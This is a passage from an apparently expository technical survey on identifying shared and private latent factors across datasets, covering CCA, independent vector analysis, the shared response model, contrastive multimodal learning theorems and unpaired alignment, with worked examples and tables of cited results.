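$$x^{[1]} = (2s_1,\ s_1 + s_2), \qquad x^{[2]} = (t_1 - t_2,\ t_2).$$

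The correlation is $\rho_1$ between $s_1$ and $t_1$, $\rho_2$ between $s_2$ and $t_2$, and zero between all other pairs. Karakasis and Saad derive the CCA directions for the first dataset as the eigenvectors of $\Sigma_{11}^{-1}\Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}\Sigma_{21}$, with the squared canonical correlations as eigenvalues. Here this matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} \rho_1^2 & (\rho_1^2 - \rho_2^2)/2 \\ 0 & \rho_2^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

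For correlations of 0.9 and 0.5, the matrix has rows $(0.81, 0.28)$ and $(0, 0.25)$. One eigenvector is $(1, 0)$, which gives $2s_1$. The other is $(-0.5, 1)$, which gives $-s_1 + (s_1 + s_2) = s_2$. CCA therefore recovers each source up to scale and sign, even though both are Gaussian.

If both correlations are 0.7, the matrix is 0.49 times the identity, and every direction is an eigenvector. CCA still recovers the two-dimensional block, but not the sources inside it. Suppose we rotate both pairs of sources by 45°, so that $s_1' = (s_1 + s_2)/\sqrt{2}$, $s_2' = (s_2 - s_1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the same for $t$. Then $s_1'$ has a correlation of $(\rho_1 + \rho_2)/2$ with its partner $t_1'$ and $(\rho_2 - \rho_1)/2$ with $t_2'$. The model requires the correlation with $t_2'$ to be zero. If both original correlations are 0.7, the new values are 0.7 and 0, so the rotated sources fit the model as well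 as the true ones. If the original correlations are 0.9 and 0.5, the new values are 0.7 and −0.2, so the model excludes this rotation.

Whitening gives the first dataset equal variance in every direction, so only correlations with the second dataset can single out a direction. If the two sources have correlations of 0.9 and 0.5, the highest correlation a direction in the whitened data can achieve with the second dataset is 0.9 along $s_1$, 0.73 halfway between the sources, and 0.5 along $s_2$. If both correlations are 0.7, the highest correlation is 0.7 in every direction, so the correlations cannot single out either source.

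### Adding a third dataset

A third dataset with sources $u_1$ and $u_2$ removes this ambiguity if $u_1$ has a correlation of 0.7 with both $s_1$ and $t_1$, while $u_2$ has a correlation of only 0.2 with $s_2$ and $t_2$. After the sources of all three datasets are rotated by 45°, the first two datasets still fit, but $s_1'$ has a correlation of $(0.2 - 0.7)/2 = -0.25$ with the wrong source in the third.

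CCA on the first and third datasets alone would have been enough here, because 0.7 and 0.2 differ. But a joint analysis can succeed even when CCA fails on every pair of datasets. Suppose the three first sources all correlate at 0.4 with one another. The second sources also correlate at 0.4 between datasets 1 and 2 and between 1 and 3, but at −0.4 between 2 and 3. Both canonical correlations are then 0.4 in every pair of datasets, so CCA finds only a block containing both sources. Flipping the signs of some sources can make the two groups' correlations match for any one pair of datasets, but not for all three pairs at once, so the three datasets together identify every source.

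A third dataset can also determine the loadings on a common cause. If each group has a single cause, the loading $\ell_1$ of the source in dataset 1 satisfies $\ell_1^2 = \rho_{12}\rho_{13}/\rho_{23}$, where $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between the sources in datasets $i$ and $j$. For the group with correlations of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, the loadings are 0.84, 0.84 and 0.24, so the source in the third dataset depends only weakly on the cause.

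Karakasis and Saad describe five classical CCA criteria that agree for two datasets but can differ for more. One of them, MAXVAR, solves an ordinary eigenvalue problem to find a single consensus variable that correlates as well as possible with a projection of every dataset. In the example with correlations of 0.7 and 0.2, MAXVAR separates the two groups of sources because their leading eigenvalues differ, at 2.4 for the first group and 1.8 for the second.

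### The conditions for independent vector analysis

Independent vector analysis (IVA) combines the strengths of CCA and ICA, because it uses dependence between datasets as well as non-Gaussian sources. It looks for unmixing matrices $W^{[k]}$ whose outputs $y^{[k]} = W^{[k]}x^{[k]}$ minimise

$$\sum_n \Big( \sum_k \mathcal{H}\big(y_n^{[k]}\big) - \mathcal{I}(y_n) \Big) - \sum_k \log \big\lvert \det W^{[k]} \big\rvert .$$

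Minimising the entropies $\mathcal{H}$ of the individual outputs favours non-Gaussian outputs, as in ICA. The mutual information $\mathcal{I}(y_n)$ measures how strongly the $n$-th outputs of all the datasets depend on each other. The last term keeps the outputs from shrinking to zero.

Matthew Anderson and colleagues (2013) worked out when this identifies the sources, in a paper also called *Independent Vector Analysis*. Call the $n$-th sources of all the datasets together the $n$-th group, and let $\alpha$ be a non-empty set of datasets. A group has an $\alpha$-Gaussian component if its members in $\alpha$ are jointly Gaussian, with a nonsingular covariance matrix $R_{n,\alpha}$, and are independent of its members outside $\alpha$. For independent, identically distributed samples, the theorem is as follows. The sources are not identifiable if and only if, for some $\alpha$, two different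 groups $m$ and $n$ both have $\alpha$-Gaussian components and

$$R_{m,\alpha} = D\, R_{n,\alpha}\, D$$

for some diagonal matrix $D$ with no zeros on its diagonal. In all other cases, each dataset's sources are identifiable up to order and scale.

The general version allows dependence between successive samples, as in a recording over time. The matrices $R$ then also cover all $V$ samples, and the condition becomes $R_{m,\alpha} = (I_V \otimes D)\,R_{n,\alpha}\,(I_V \otimes D)$. Two Gaussian sources may therefore be identifiable simply because they fluctuate at different speeds. The proof shows that the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the likelihood changes under small changes to the unmixing matrices, is singular exactly in the non-identifiable cases.

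If all sources have unit variance, the entries of $D$ can only be 1 or −1. "Proportional" dependence then means that two groups have the same correlations, apart from consistent sign changes. This covers the two-dataset case in which both correlations are 0.7.

The case where $\alpha$ contains a single dataset matters most for private factors. Each $R$ is then a single variance, and any variance can be rescaled into any other. Adding other datasets therefore cannot separate two private Gaussian sources in the same dataset. This problem does not arise when there is only one private Gaussian source among shared ones.

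When no source depends on its counterparts in other datasets, IVA reduces to a separate ICA for each dataset, and the sources are identifiable only if each dataset contains at most one Gaussian source. Identifiability can also fail when sources depend on their counterparts in only some of the datasets. *Independent vector analysis* (2025), an introduction for statisticians, gives an example in which two groups of sources span five datasets. In both groups, the sources in datasets 2, 3 and 4 are Gaussian with matching covariances and are independent of those in datasets 1 and 5. The sources are not identifiable, whatever the distributions in datasets 1 and 5.

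Separating the sources is not enough to match them across datasets. Anderson and colleagues prove that, when the sources are identifiable, their order is the same in all datasets if and only if the datasets cannot be divided into two nonempty sets such that, for two of the groups, the members in one set are independent of the members in the other. For example, suppose two groups each link dataset 1 with 2 and dataset 3 with 4, but have no dependence between these two pairs. The data then do not determine which source in the first pair belongs with which in the second. Researchers who run ICA separately on each dataset must always do this matching themselves, even when the datasets depend on each other.

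*The Extended "Sequentially Drilled" Joint Congruence Transformation* (Weiss, Yeredor and colleagues, 2020) mentions colour photographs as a natural application. Two photographs are superimposed, with different unknown weights in the red, green and blue layers. Each layer is a dataset with two sources. The two photographs are independent, but the red, green and blue layers of each photograph usually correlate strongly.

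### Near-ties and simulations with known sources

Equal correlations make recovery impossible, and nearly equal ones make it expensive. Anderson and colleagues derive a lower bound on the average leakage, meaning the power of one source that remains in the estimate of another, relative to the power of the source being estimated. For two datasets and two Gaussian groups with correlations $a$ and $b$, their bound on the leakage into the first group's estimates, added over both datasets, works out as

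$$\frac{1 - a^2}{V}\left( \frac{1 - ab}{(a - b)^2} + \frac{1 + ab}{(a + b)^2} \right),$$

where $V$ is the number of samples. Swapping $a$ and $b$ gives the leakage into the second group's estimates.

| Correlations of the two groups | Minimum leakage into the first, times $V$ | Minimum leakage into the second, times $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 30 | 38 |
| 0.7 and 0.69 | 2,637 | 2,709 |
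| 0.7 and 0.7 | unbounded | unbounded |
| 0.7 and 0.7, with the third dataset above | 2.9 | 5.1 |

A thousand samples are plenty when the correlations are 0.9 and 0.5, but almost useless when they are 0.7 and 0.69. Adding a third dataset helps far more than collecting more samples from the first two. Among elliptical distributions, whose density is constant on ellipses, Gaussian sources have the highest bound for given covariances, so other elliptical sources can only make the problem easier.

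Anderson and colleagues tested an independent vector analysis (IVA) algorithm on five simulated datasets with three sources each, running 1,000 trials for each combination of sample size and distribution shape. A trial succeeded if the algorithm separated the sources in every dataset and put them in the same order across datasets. With 100 samples and the most extreme shape reported, 98% of trials succeeded, and every other setting exceeded 99.5%. In successful trials, the average leakage approached the theoretical minimum as the number of samples increased. In failed trials, the algorithm stopped at a local optimum that separated the sources within each dataset but matched them wrongly between datasets.

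They then made the sources within each group uncorrelated, but the sources were still dependent unless they were Gaussian. As their distribution approached a Gaussian, this dependence vanished and the minimum leakage grew without limit, as the theorem predicts.

These conditions are favourable because the data followed the model exactly and, in the main experiment, the algorithm was given the shape of the sources' distribution. On real data, the researcher has to choose a distribution, such as a multivariate Gaussian, Laplace or Student's t, and a poor choice can degrade the result. A Gaussian model uses only correlations, so it cannot separate two groups with equal correlations even if the true sources are far from Gaussian.

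### The shared response model

Comparisons of networks often involve more than two. The shared response model, which comes from brain imaging, represents all of them as rotated copies of one common set of responses. Let the columns of $X_i$ be network $i$'s activations for the same inputs. The model minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert X_i - W_i S \rVert_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad W_i^\top W_i = I,$$

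where $S$ has $k$ rows and contains the shared responses. For fixed $S$, each $W_i$ is a Procrustes problem. For fixed $W_i$, the best $S$ is the average of the $W_i^\top X_i$. A simple algorithm alternates between these two steps, but it may stop at a local optimum because the problem is not convex. Even at the best solution, one can rotate $S$ and undo the rotation in every $W_i$, so the shared responses are identifiable at most as a block with its distances and angles.

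*Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applied the model to image classifiers. It first proved that the model fits two networks perfectly if and only if they have the same similarities between inputs, $X_1^\top X_1 = X_2^\top X_2$. A perfect fit means $X_i = W_iS$, so both similarity matrices equal $(W_iS)^\top(W_iS) = S^\top S$. Conversely, if the similarity matrices are equal, the networks have singular value decompositions $X_i = U_i \Sigma V^\top$ with the same $\Sigma$ and $V$, so $S = \Sigma V^\top$ and $W_i = U_i$ fit exactly. In a simulation, the method recovered the shared similarities from ten sets of activations that were rotations of one another.

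They then trained 40 networks, half of them small convolutional networks and half ResNet-18s, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They fitted the model on some held-out images and tested it on others. In the last hidden layer of the small networks, the model explained 91% of the variance for CIFAR-10 and 89% for CIFAR-100. It explained less in earlier layers and in the ResNet-18s.

These figures are weaker evidence for a common geometry than they seem. In the earlier example of four points, $(\pm1, 0)$ and $(0, \pm1)$, and a copy with the first coordinate tripled, the shared response model explains 83% of the variance even though no rotation relates the two sets. The measure also favours high-variance directions, which in the last layer of a classifier mostly separate the classes. A low-variance concept that only some of the networks represent could easily lie in the remaining 9%. Even so, the assumption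 of near-rotations has worked fairly well elsewhere, as in Murphy and Brostow's maps between language models.

### Choosing dimensions, penalties and sample sizes

The number of shared dimensions is hard to infer from canonical correlations computed on the data used for fitting, because these can be large even when the datasets share nothing. For two unrelated Gaussian datasets of width $d$ with $n > 2d$ inputs, the largest canonical correlation is about $2\sqrt{c(1-c)}$, where $c = d/n$.

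| Inputs, with $d = 500$ | Largest canonical correlation by chance |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 0.60 |
| 50,000 | 0.20 |

A safer way to choose the number of shared dimensions is to fit CCA on half the inputs, measure the correlation of each canonical pair on the other half, and keep the pairs whose correlations exceed those obtained with shuffled inputs. Keeping too many dimensions includes pairs that correlate in the first half but not in the second, while keeping too few discards pairs that still correlate in the second half.

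When there are few inputs, a ridge penalty stabilises CCA by adding a constant $\lambda$ to each variance in each dataset's covariance matrix. The penalty also makes CCA favour high-variance directions, so it can miss a shared source with low variance. In the example with $c$ and $p_1$, with unlimited data, the penalty has the following effect.

| $\lambda$ | Projection found in the first dataset | Actual correlation between the two projections |
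|---|---|---|
| 0 | $c$ | 1 |
| 0.01 | $1.01c + 0.1p_1$ | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | $1.1c + p_1$ | 0.55 |
| 1 | $2c + 10p_1$ | 0.04 |

A penalty of 1 hides the shared source almost completely, even though it is small compared with the first coordinate's variance of 101. A penalty that is too weak leaves a large gap between the correlations in the two halves, while one that is too strong makes both correlations low. The researcher can try several values and keep the one that gives the highest correlation on inputs not used for fitting.

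Refitting on different subsets of the inputs shows whether the data determine individual sources or only a block of them. If the subspace stays the same but the directions inside it rotate, some canonical correlations are probably too close together to separate those directions. The researcher can then report the block as a whole, add a dataset in which the correlations differ, or use an IVA model that exploits non-Gaussian sources.

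Labels can also determine the rotation. *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (Łazęcka and Szczurek, 2026) chooses the transformation that best aligns each coordinate with one observed variable, and applies this method to image models such as CLIP and DINOv2. The paper proves that forcing the coordinates to be uncorrelated can reduce the alignment. If two variables correlate at 0.8 and the representation contains both exactly, two uncorrelated coordinates reach an average correlation of at most 0.89 with them. ICA and IVA have a similar limitation because they assume independent sources. For example, an object's size and weight tend to be correlated, so a method that requires independent sources cannot recover both exactly.

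## Separating shared from private factors in paired data with nonlinear encoders

CCA and independent vector analysis assume linear mixtures, but the pixels in a photo are a nonlinear function of an object's position and the lighting. If the mixture can be nonlinear, even independent, non-Gaussian sources are not identifiable from a single dataset.

### Why one dataset is not enough

Suppose two sources are independent standard Gaussians, and each point $(s_1, s_2)$ is rotated about the origin by 45° times its distance from the origin. This moves (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) and (2, 0) to (0, 2). Each circle around the origin turns as a whole, so the distribution of points doesn't change. The new coordinates are therefore also independent Gaussians, but each mixes both sources. A network that inverts the imaging process could arrive at either pair of coordinates, and both would fit the images equally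 well.

As Daunhawer and colleagues recount, Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that the sources of a nonlinear mixture cannot be recovered from independent samples without further assumptions. Non-Gaussian sources don't help here as they do in linear ICA, because a nonlinear model can first turn each source into a Gaussian with a one-variable transformation.

A second dataset can exclude such twists. Suppose it contains noisy versions $t_1$ and $t_2$ of the same sources, so that $t_1$ is informative only about $s_1$, and $t_2$ only about $s_2$. After the twist, each new source depends on both $t_1$ and $t_2$. Twisting the second dataset the same way doesn't restore the one-to-one match, because noise changes a point's distance from the origin and therefore how far it turns. If $s = (2, 0)$ and $t = (1, 0)$, the first point turns by 90° and the second by only 45°. Without noise, $t$ equals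 $s$, both points turn by the same angle, and the twisted sources match as well as the true ones. Gresele and co-authors (2019) showed that two views can identify independent sources one by one if the views share a signal but are otherwise sufficiently distinct.

Factors that take exactly the same value in both datasets are therefore hard to identify individually, even though they are the factors that contrastive learning recovers best as a block.

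### The contrastive loss and its limit

Contrastive learning trains one encoder for each modality, $g_1$ for photographs and $g_2$ for captions, to match each photograph with its own caption. From a batch of $K$ pairs, with encodings $a_i = g_1(x_1^i)$ and $b_j = g_2(x_2^j)$, the loss for photograph $i$ is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(a_i, b_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(a_i, b_j)/\tau\big)},$$

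where sim is a similarity score and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. This loss is known as InfoNCE. With two modalities, one usually averages it with the same loss for picking the right photograph for each caption.

Let the similarity be minus the squared distance and $\tau = 1$. If a photograph's correct caption lies at distance 0 and two wrong captions lie at distances 1 and 2, the correct caption gets a probability of $1/(1 + 0.37 + 0.02) = 0.72$, and the loss is 0.33. Moving the nearer wrong caption out to distance 2 lowers the loss to 0.04. If both encoders map everything to the same point, the loss is $\log 3 = 1.10$, the same as for guessing at random. The numerator therefore rewards agreement within pairs, and the denominator penalises encodings that crowd together.

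For this similarity and temperature, as $K$ grows, the loss behaves like

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_1(x_1) - g_2(x_2) \rVert \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(H\big(g_1(x_1)\big) + H\big(g_2(x_2)\big)\Big).$$

The first term measures disagreement between paired encodings. The entropies $H$ measure how widely the encodings spread. If the encodings must stay inside a unit cube, the entropies are largest when the encodings fill the cube evenly.

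### What the theorem assumes

Daunhawer and colleagues divide the factors into shared factors $c$, private factors $m_1$ and $m_2$, and partly shared factors $s$, such as the object's colour in their artificial captioned images. Their theorem states that any pair of smooth encoders that minimises the limiting loss block-identifies $c$, under these conditions:

1. The shared factors have exactly the same values in both modalities.
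2. Every partly shared factor has some chance of changing between the modalities, and the changes vary smoothly.
3. The private factors of one modality are independent of all the factors that generate the other.
4. Each observation determines all of its own factors, through a smooth function with a smooth inverse.
5. All factors are continuous, and their joint density is positive almost everywhere.
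6. Each encoder outputs exactly as many numbers as there are shared factors, within a unit cube.

The theorem allows shared factors to depend on each other and to influence the partly shared ones, so it doesn't require the independence that ICA assumes.

The proof first shows that perfect agreement and maximal spread are possible together. Both encoders can extract $c$, then replace $c_1$ with its percentile, $c_2$ with its percentile among inputs that have the same $c_1$, and so on. The outputs are the same for both modalities, and they are independent and uniform, so they spread evenly over the cube. Every minimiser must therefore achieve both properties.

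Perfect agreement then prevents the encodings from depending on the private factors. If the photograph's encoding changed when only the lighting changed, the two encodings would disagree, because the caption and its encoding don't depend on the lighting. Since nearby combinations of factors all have positive density, this would happen with positive probability, which contradicts perfect agreement. A similar argument rules out dependence on the partly shared factors, since each sometimes changes in one modality but not the other.

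Each encoding is now a function of $c$ alone, and requiring the encodings to be spread uniformly makes this function invertible. An encoder that ignored one of two shared factors would map the data to a curve instead of filling a square. An encoder that gave different values of $c$ the same encoding would also fail. For example, if $c$ is uniform between −1 and 1, the encoding $c^2$ is the same for $c$ and $-c$, and its values are concentrated near 0 rather than uniform.

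### Why the factors stay mixed within the block

Suppose both encoders have found the shared factors $(z_1, z_2)$ and then both apply the function

$$h(z_1, z_2) = (z_1 + z_2^3,\ z_2).$$

The function $(z_1, z_2) \mapsto (z_1 + z_2^3, z_2)$ sends (1, 2) to (9, 2), and subtracting $2^3 = 8$ from 9 undoes it. Paired encodings still agree if both encoders apply this function, and the entropy doesn't change because the function's Jacobian determinant is 1 everywhere. Restricting the encodings to a cube would require spreading the mixed values evenly again by replacing them with their percentiles, but those percentiles would still depend on both $z_1$ and $z_2$. No amount of training on this loss would therefore separate $z_1$ from $z_2$.

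The mixing matters when interpreting single coordinates or fitting linear probes. The encoder's first coordinate is 9 for both inputs (1, 2) and (9, 0), although their values of $z_1$ are 1 and 9. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent standard Gaussians, the best linear probe for $z_1$ explains only one seventh of its variance, while a nonlinear decoder recovers it exactly.

Unlike the theorem about identical predictions, this one connects the encodings to the true factors, but only up to an invertible nonlinear function.

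### Simulations with known factors

To test the theorem, Daunhawer and colleagues generated Gaussian factors and mixed them with a different random three-layer network for each modality. They trained encoders of the correct size and measured the fraction of each factor's variance ($R^2$) that a nonlinear regression could predict from the encodings. The table shows averages over three training runs.

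| Chance that a partly shared factor changes | Dependence | Shared | Partly shared | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | none | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | within each group of factors | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | shared factors influence partly shared ones | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | both | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

The 0.87 would be a failure if the encoders had stored the partly shared factors, but a regression can also predict those factors from the shared ones. To test this, the researchers trained the encoders ten times as long and then shuffled the shared factors among the test samples, which broke the link between the two kinds of factors. The score fell from 0.87 to 0.03, so these encoders had stored almost nothing beyond the shared factors.

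When the factors within each group were dependent, however, 0.50 remained after the shuffle, so those encoders did store partly shared information. Daunhawer and colleagues explain that correlated shared factors have fewer effective dimensions and leave room for other information. The theorem also covers correlated factors, so training apparently did not reach the exact minimum.

### Images, captions and the size of the encoder

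The researchers also trained encoders on 125,000 pairs from the artificial image–caption dataset and varied the number of output dimensions. Encodings with at least three or four dimensions captured the three shared factors (shape, horizontal position and height) well, and larger encodings also captured the object's colour. In a version of the dataset where colour was independent of position, colour appeared only in encodings with more than four dimensions. Rotation, spotlight position and background colour were mostly absent at every size.

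The encodings also contained the type of phrase, which is private to the caption, although the theorem rules this out. A classifier identified it with 48–80% accuracy, compared with 20% by guessing. The likely cause is that the shared factors are discrete. Seven shapes and nine positions give only 63 combinations, which cannot fill a cube, so the spread term rewards any additional variation. Simulations fit this explanation. When the shared factors were discrete, partly shared information leaked into the encodings, and more leaked when those factors had fewer categories. Nothing leaked when only the other factors were discrete.

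A further experiment paired images of a rubber teapot with images of a metallic one and used only continuous factors. The encodings captured the teapot's position. When the factors were independent, the encodings left out colours, rotation and spotlight position at every encoding size tested. This result supports the theorem better than the caption experiment does, although the image encoders in both experiments used cosine similarity, which the theorem doesn't cover.

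The correct encoding size is rarely known in advance. One heuristic is to plot the loss on held-out pairs against the encoding size and look for a bend. In the simulation, the bend was at 5, the correct number. For images and captions, it was between 2 and 4, and the correct number was 3. The encodings of large models trained on photographs and captions usually have hundreds of dimensions, so they probably contain partly shared factors as well.

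Nonlinear encoders can also produce agreement where nothing is shared. Karakasis and Saad warn that the transformations themselves can create a high correlation, especially when they come from a rich class. A sufficiently flexible pair of encoders could memorise the training set by mapping both members of each pair to a point that no other pair uses, even if the pairings had been shuffled. On new pairs shuffled the same way, these encoders would have an average loss of at least $\log K$, the loss from uniform guessing.

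### Factors that influence other modalities without being shared

Genes influence sleep, but a sleep recording doesn't reveal a person's genes. The theorem for contrastive learning doesn't cover this case, because it requires a factor to be recoverable from both modalities. In *Causal Representation Learning from Multi-Modal Biomedical Observations*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2024) give each modality its own factors and allow these to influence factors in other modalities. Each modality also has private factors that don't influence other modalities.

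Their first theorem block-identifies the linked factors of each modality, separating them from the private ones. It assumes that the observations in each modality determine that modality's factors, and that a small change in any combination of its linked factors changes the observations in the other modalities. The second condition is only local. For example, $y = x^2$ satisfies it everywhere except at 0, although the sign of $x$ can't be recovered from $y$.

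Their second theorem identifies individual factors by counting causal links between modalities. Suppose three modalities have two factors each, and the first factor of modality 1 influences the first of modality 2, which influences the first of modality 3. The second factors form a separate chain, making four links in total. If a model replaces the first factor of modality 2 with a mixture of both factors, it needs two more links, one from the second factor of modality 1 to the mixture and one from the second factor of modality 2 to the first of modality 3. If every possible mixture adds links in this way, the models with the fewest links have unmixed factors. In practice, the training objective penalises links.

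In simulations, the method recovered the true causal graph exactly. It recovered the factors more accurately when the links were sparser. A harder test used images of digits and clothes, in which the digit's horizontal position influenced the clothing item's vertical position. The method achieved a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.85, compared with 0.63 for contrastive learning. The MCC is the average correlation between each true factor and the one learned coordinate matched to it, so a value of 1 means component identification.

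Sun and colleagues also applied the method to sleep recordings and retinal images. A causal discovery algorithm linked a learned sleep factor to blood oxygen, the retinal factors to age, and the right retina to left-hand grip strength. The researchers report that all three links agree with earlier studies. But nobody knows the true factors in these data, and plausible links to age or oxygen could appear even if each coordinate mixed several factors.

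### Factors shared by only some modalities

An MRI scan and a blood test may both reflect inflammation while a genetic test does not. Benhamza, Clausel and Tami (2026), in *Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing*, allow any subset of modalities to share factors. They prove that the factors common to each subset are block-identified if the factors specific to different modalities are independent given the shared ones, and if causal influence runs only from shared to specific factors.

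They also assume less about the mixing functions, so an observation can have more dimensions than there are factors. This adds little in practice, because the contrastive theorem already allows the possible images to form a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels.

They adapt the link-counting argument to identify components and add a demanding condition. For every modality, there must be another with which it shares no factors, and no third modality may share factors with both. Two modalities that share a factor cannot satisfy this on their own, but four modalities can if the first shares factors only with the second and the third only with the fourth. There must also be causal links between modalities that share no factors, because the argument counts only those links.

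| Simulated data | $R^2$, new method | $R^2$, contrastive | MCC, new method | MCC, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 modalities | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| 3 modalities | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 4 modalities | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The contrastive method in this comparison comes from Yao and colleagues (2024) and has only a block guarantee. The new method's encodings contain more information about the factors, but its individual coordinates match them no better. A correlation of 0.69 means a coordinate accounts for about 48% of its factor's variance, which is far from component identification. On the artificial image–caption dataset, the MCC was 0.81 for the new method and 0.82 for the contrastive one. The component theorem also doesn't cover that dataset, because the dataset has only two modalities and they share factors.

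### Data paired two modalities at a time

Few datasets contain a photograph, a caption and a tactile recording of the same object, but datasets with two of the three are easier to find. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal LLMs under Pairwise Modalities*, ask when such pairs are enough. For each modality $i$, they consider all the modalities $j$ that someone has paired with it, and the matrix $A_j$ of derivatives that gives the change in modality $j$ when one of modality $i$'s shared factors changes slightly. The shared factors of modality $i$ are block-identified if no direction of change is invisible to all of these partners, or equivalently if

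$$G = \sum_j A_j^\top A_j$$

is invertible. Each observation must also determine its own factors, as in the earlier theorems.

Suppose photographs have two shared factors, shape and hardness. If captions reveal only shape, with $A = (1, 0)$, and touch reveals only hardness, with $A = (0, 1)$, then $G$ is the identity matrix and both factors are recoverable as a block, although neither partner alone would be enough. If both partners instead depend only on the sum of the factors, with $A = (1, 1)$ and $A = (2, 2)$, every entry of $G$ is 5 and its determinant is 0. Increasing one factor while decreasing the other by the same amount then has no effect on either partner.

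The proof compares two models that fit all the pairs. If the second model's private factors change while its shared factors stay fixed, no partner's data change, so any resulting change in the true shared factors must also leave every partner's data unchanged. If every direction of change in the true shared factors would alter at least one partner's data, those factors can't change at all, so they depend only on the second model's shared factors. In an appendix, Li and colleagues also derive component identification by adding a sparsity condition and largely following the argument of Sun and colleagues.

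Their experiments added 3D shapes and touch to Qwen3-Omni, a large model for text, images, audio and video, without changing the model's weights. They trained on 3D–text, touch–text and touch–image pairs. The system classified 3D objects into 40 categories with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 53.2% for a simple adapter on the same model. Accuracy fell to 54.7% without the contrastive loss and to 4.1% without the loss for reconstructing each modality. Guessing would give 2.5%.

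These results show that the system is useful, but they don't test identifiability, because the true factors are unknown. The most impressive result, on 3D shapes, also doesn't show any benefit from combining partners, because the shapes had only one, text. Touch had two partners, and the system scored 5.22 on a ten-point scale, compared with 5.03 for the best earlier model.

| Result | Required data | Central assumption | Identifies | Test with known factors |
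|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daunhawer and colleagues | two paired modalities | shared factors are identical in both | shared block | $R^2$ of 0.95–1.00 for shared factors |
| Sun and colleagues | two or more modalities, all paired | every linked factor affects other modalities; links are sparse | linked block, then components | MCC of 0.85 on digits and clothes |
| Benhamza and colleagues | several modalities, all paired | some modalities share nothing; links are sparse | block for each subset, then components | MCC of 0.63–0.76 in simulations |
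| Li and colleagues | pairs of modalities | partners together reveal every shared direction | shared block of each modality | none |

### Assumptions that data can check

A researcher with held-out pairs and a few labelled factors can look for several violations.

| Assumption | Check | Symptom if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair shows the same shared factors | inspect the held-out pairs whose encodings disagree most | wrong captions or hidden objects among them |
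| The encoder has the right size | vary the size and predict labelled factors | too small: shared factors are missing; too large: partly shared ones appear |
| Private factors are independent of the other modality | predict image brightness from the captions alone | accuracy above chance |
| Shared factors are continuous | count the known categories | private factors, such as phrasing, appear in the encodings |
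| Agreement is not memorised | compare the loss on training and held-out pairs | low on training pairs, near $\log K$ on held-out pairs |

Another useful test is to change a private factor. If someone photographs the same object under a different lamp, or rewords its caption without changing the meaning, the shared encoding should stay almost the same.

### Assumptions that data cannot test

These checks work only for measured factors. As with CCA, an unrecorded common cause of lighting and phrasing counts as shared, and the only sign of it is that the encodings become less useful on photographs from other sources.

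It is equally hard to establish whether each observation determines all of its factors. If paired encodings don't agree closely at any encoder size, the captions may be omitting a factor that is fully shared, or the factor may be only partly shared, and the same pairs are consistent with both explanations.

Link counting depends on an unobserved causal graph. If every factor in one modality already influences every factor in the others, mixing factors adds no links. Repeated training runs may then produce different coordinates with the same fit and number of links, which a retraining check would reveal.

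A worse failure produces no symptom. Suppose two factors $z_1$ and $z_2$ influence one factor of another modality through their sum and a second factor through their difference. The true graph has four links, but a model that uses $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$ as its coordinates needs only two, so the penalty on links favours that model. Every training run could then arrive at the same two coordinates, even though both are mixtures of $z_1$ and $z_2$.

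## Aligning representations without paired samples

The methods so far have relied on knowing which caption belongs to which photograph. In the general problem that Karakasis and Saad describe, this pairing is the only side information a researcher has, and sometimes even that is missing. Biologists, for example, can photograph a cell or sequence its genetic material, but each technique destroys the cell, so no cell appears in both datasets. The researcher then has two clouds of vectors with no known correspondence, but can still look for a map that gives the first cloud the same distribution as the second.

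### Four clusters on a square

Suppose a vision network places photographs in four tight clusters at the corners of a square: dogs at (1, 1), cats at (−1, 1), boats at (−1, −1) and cars at (1, −1). A language network places texts about the same things at the same corners, so the correct map leaves every point where it is. If each cluster contains a quarter of the points, eight rigid maps take one set of clusters exactly onto the other: rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and reflections in the two axes and the two diagonals. The correct map matches all four clusters correctly, each diagonal reflection matches two, and the other five maps match none. On average, the eight maps match one cluster in four correctly, the same as random guessing.

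Clusters of unequal size can break the tie between the correct map and the wrong ones. The table lists the cluster weights in the order dogs, cats, boats, cars. The best wrong map puts too many points at some corners and too few at others. The last column gives the total excess, which equals the total shortfall, as a share of all points.

| Weights | Maps that match perfectly | Mismatch of the best wrong map |
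|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1 | 20% |

A distribution shows how many points lie in each region without identifying individual points. With equal weights, any test that compares only the two distributions gives the same result for all eight maps, however much data there is. In the third row, the correct map is unique, but it takes about 20,000 points for a one-percentage-point difference between two clusters to equal two standard errors.

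The wrong map can even give a perfect match. Suppose the photographs are 40% dogs, 30% cats, 20% boats and 10% cars, while the texts are 30% dogs, 40% cats, 10% boats and 20% cars. The reflection that swaps dogs with cats and boats with cars then matches perfectly, while the correct map has a mismatch of 20%.

Nonlinear maps make the problem worse because they can send the four clusters to the four corners in any of 24 ways and also rearrange the points inside each cluster.

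### Conditions on the sources

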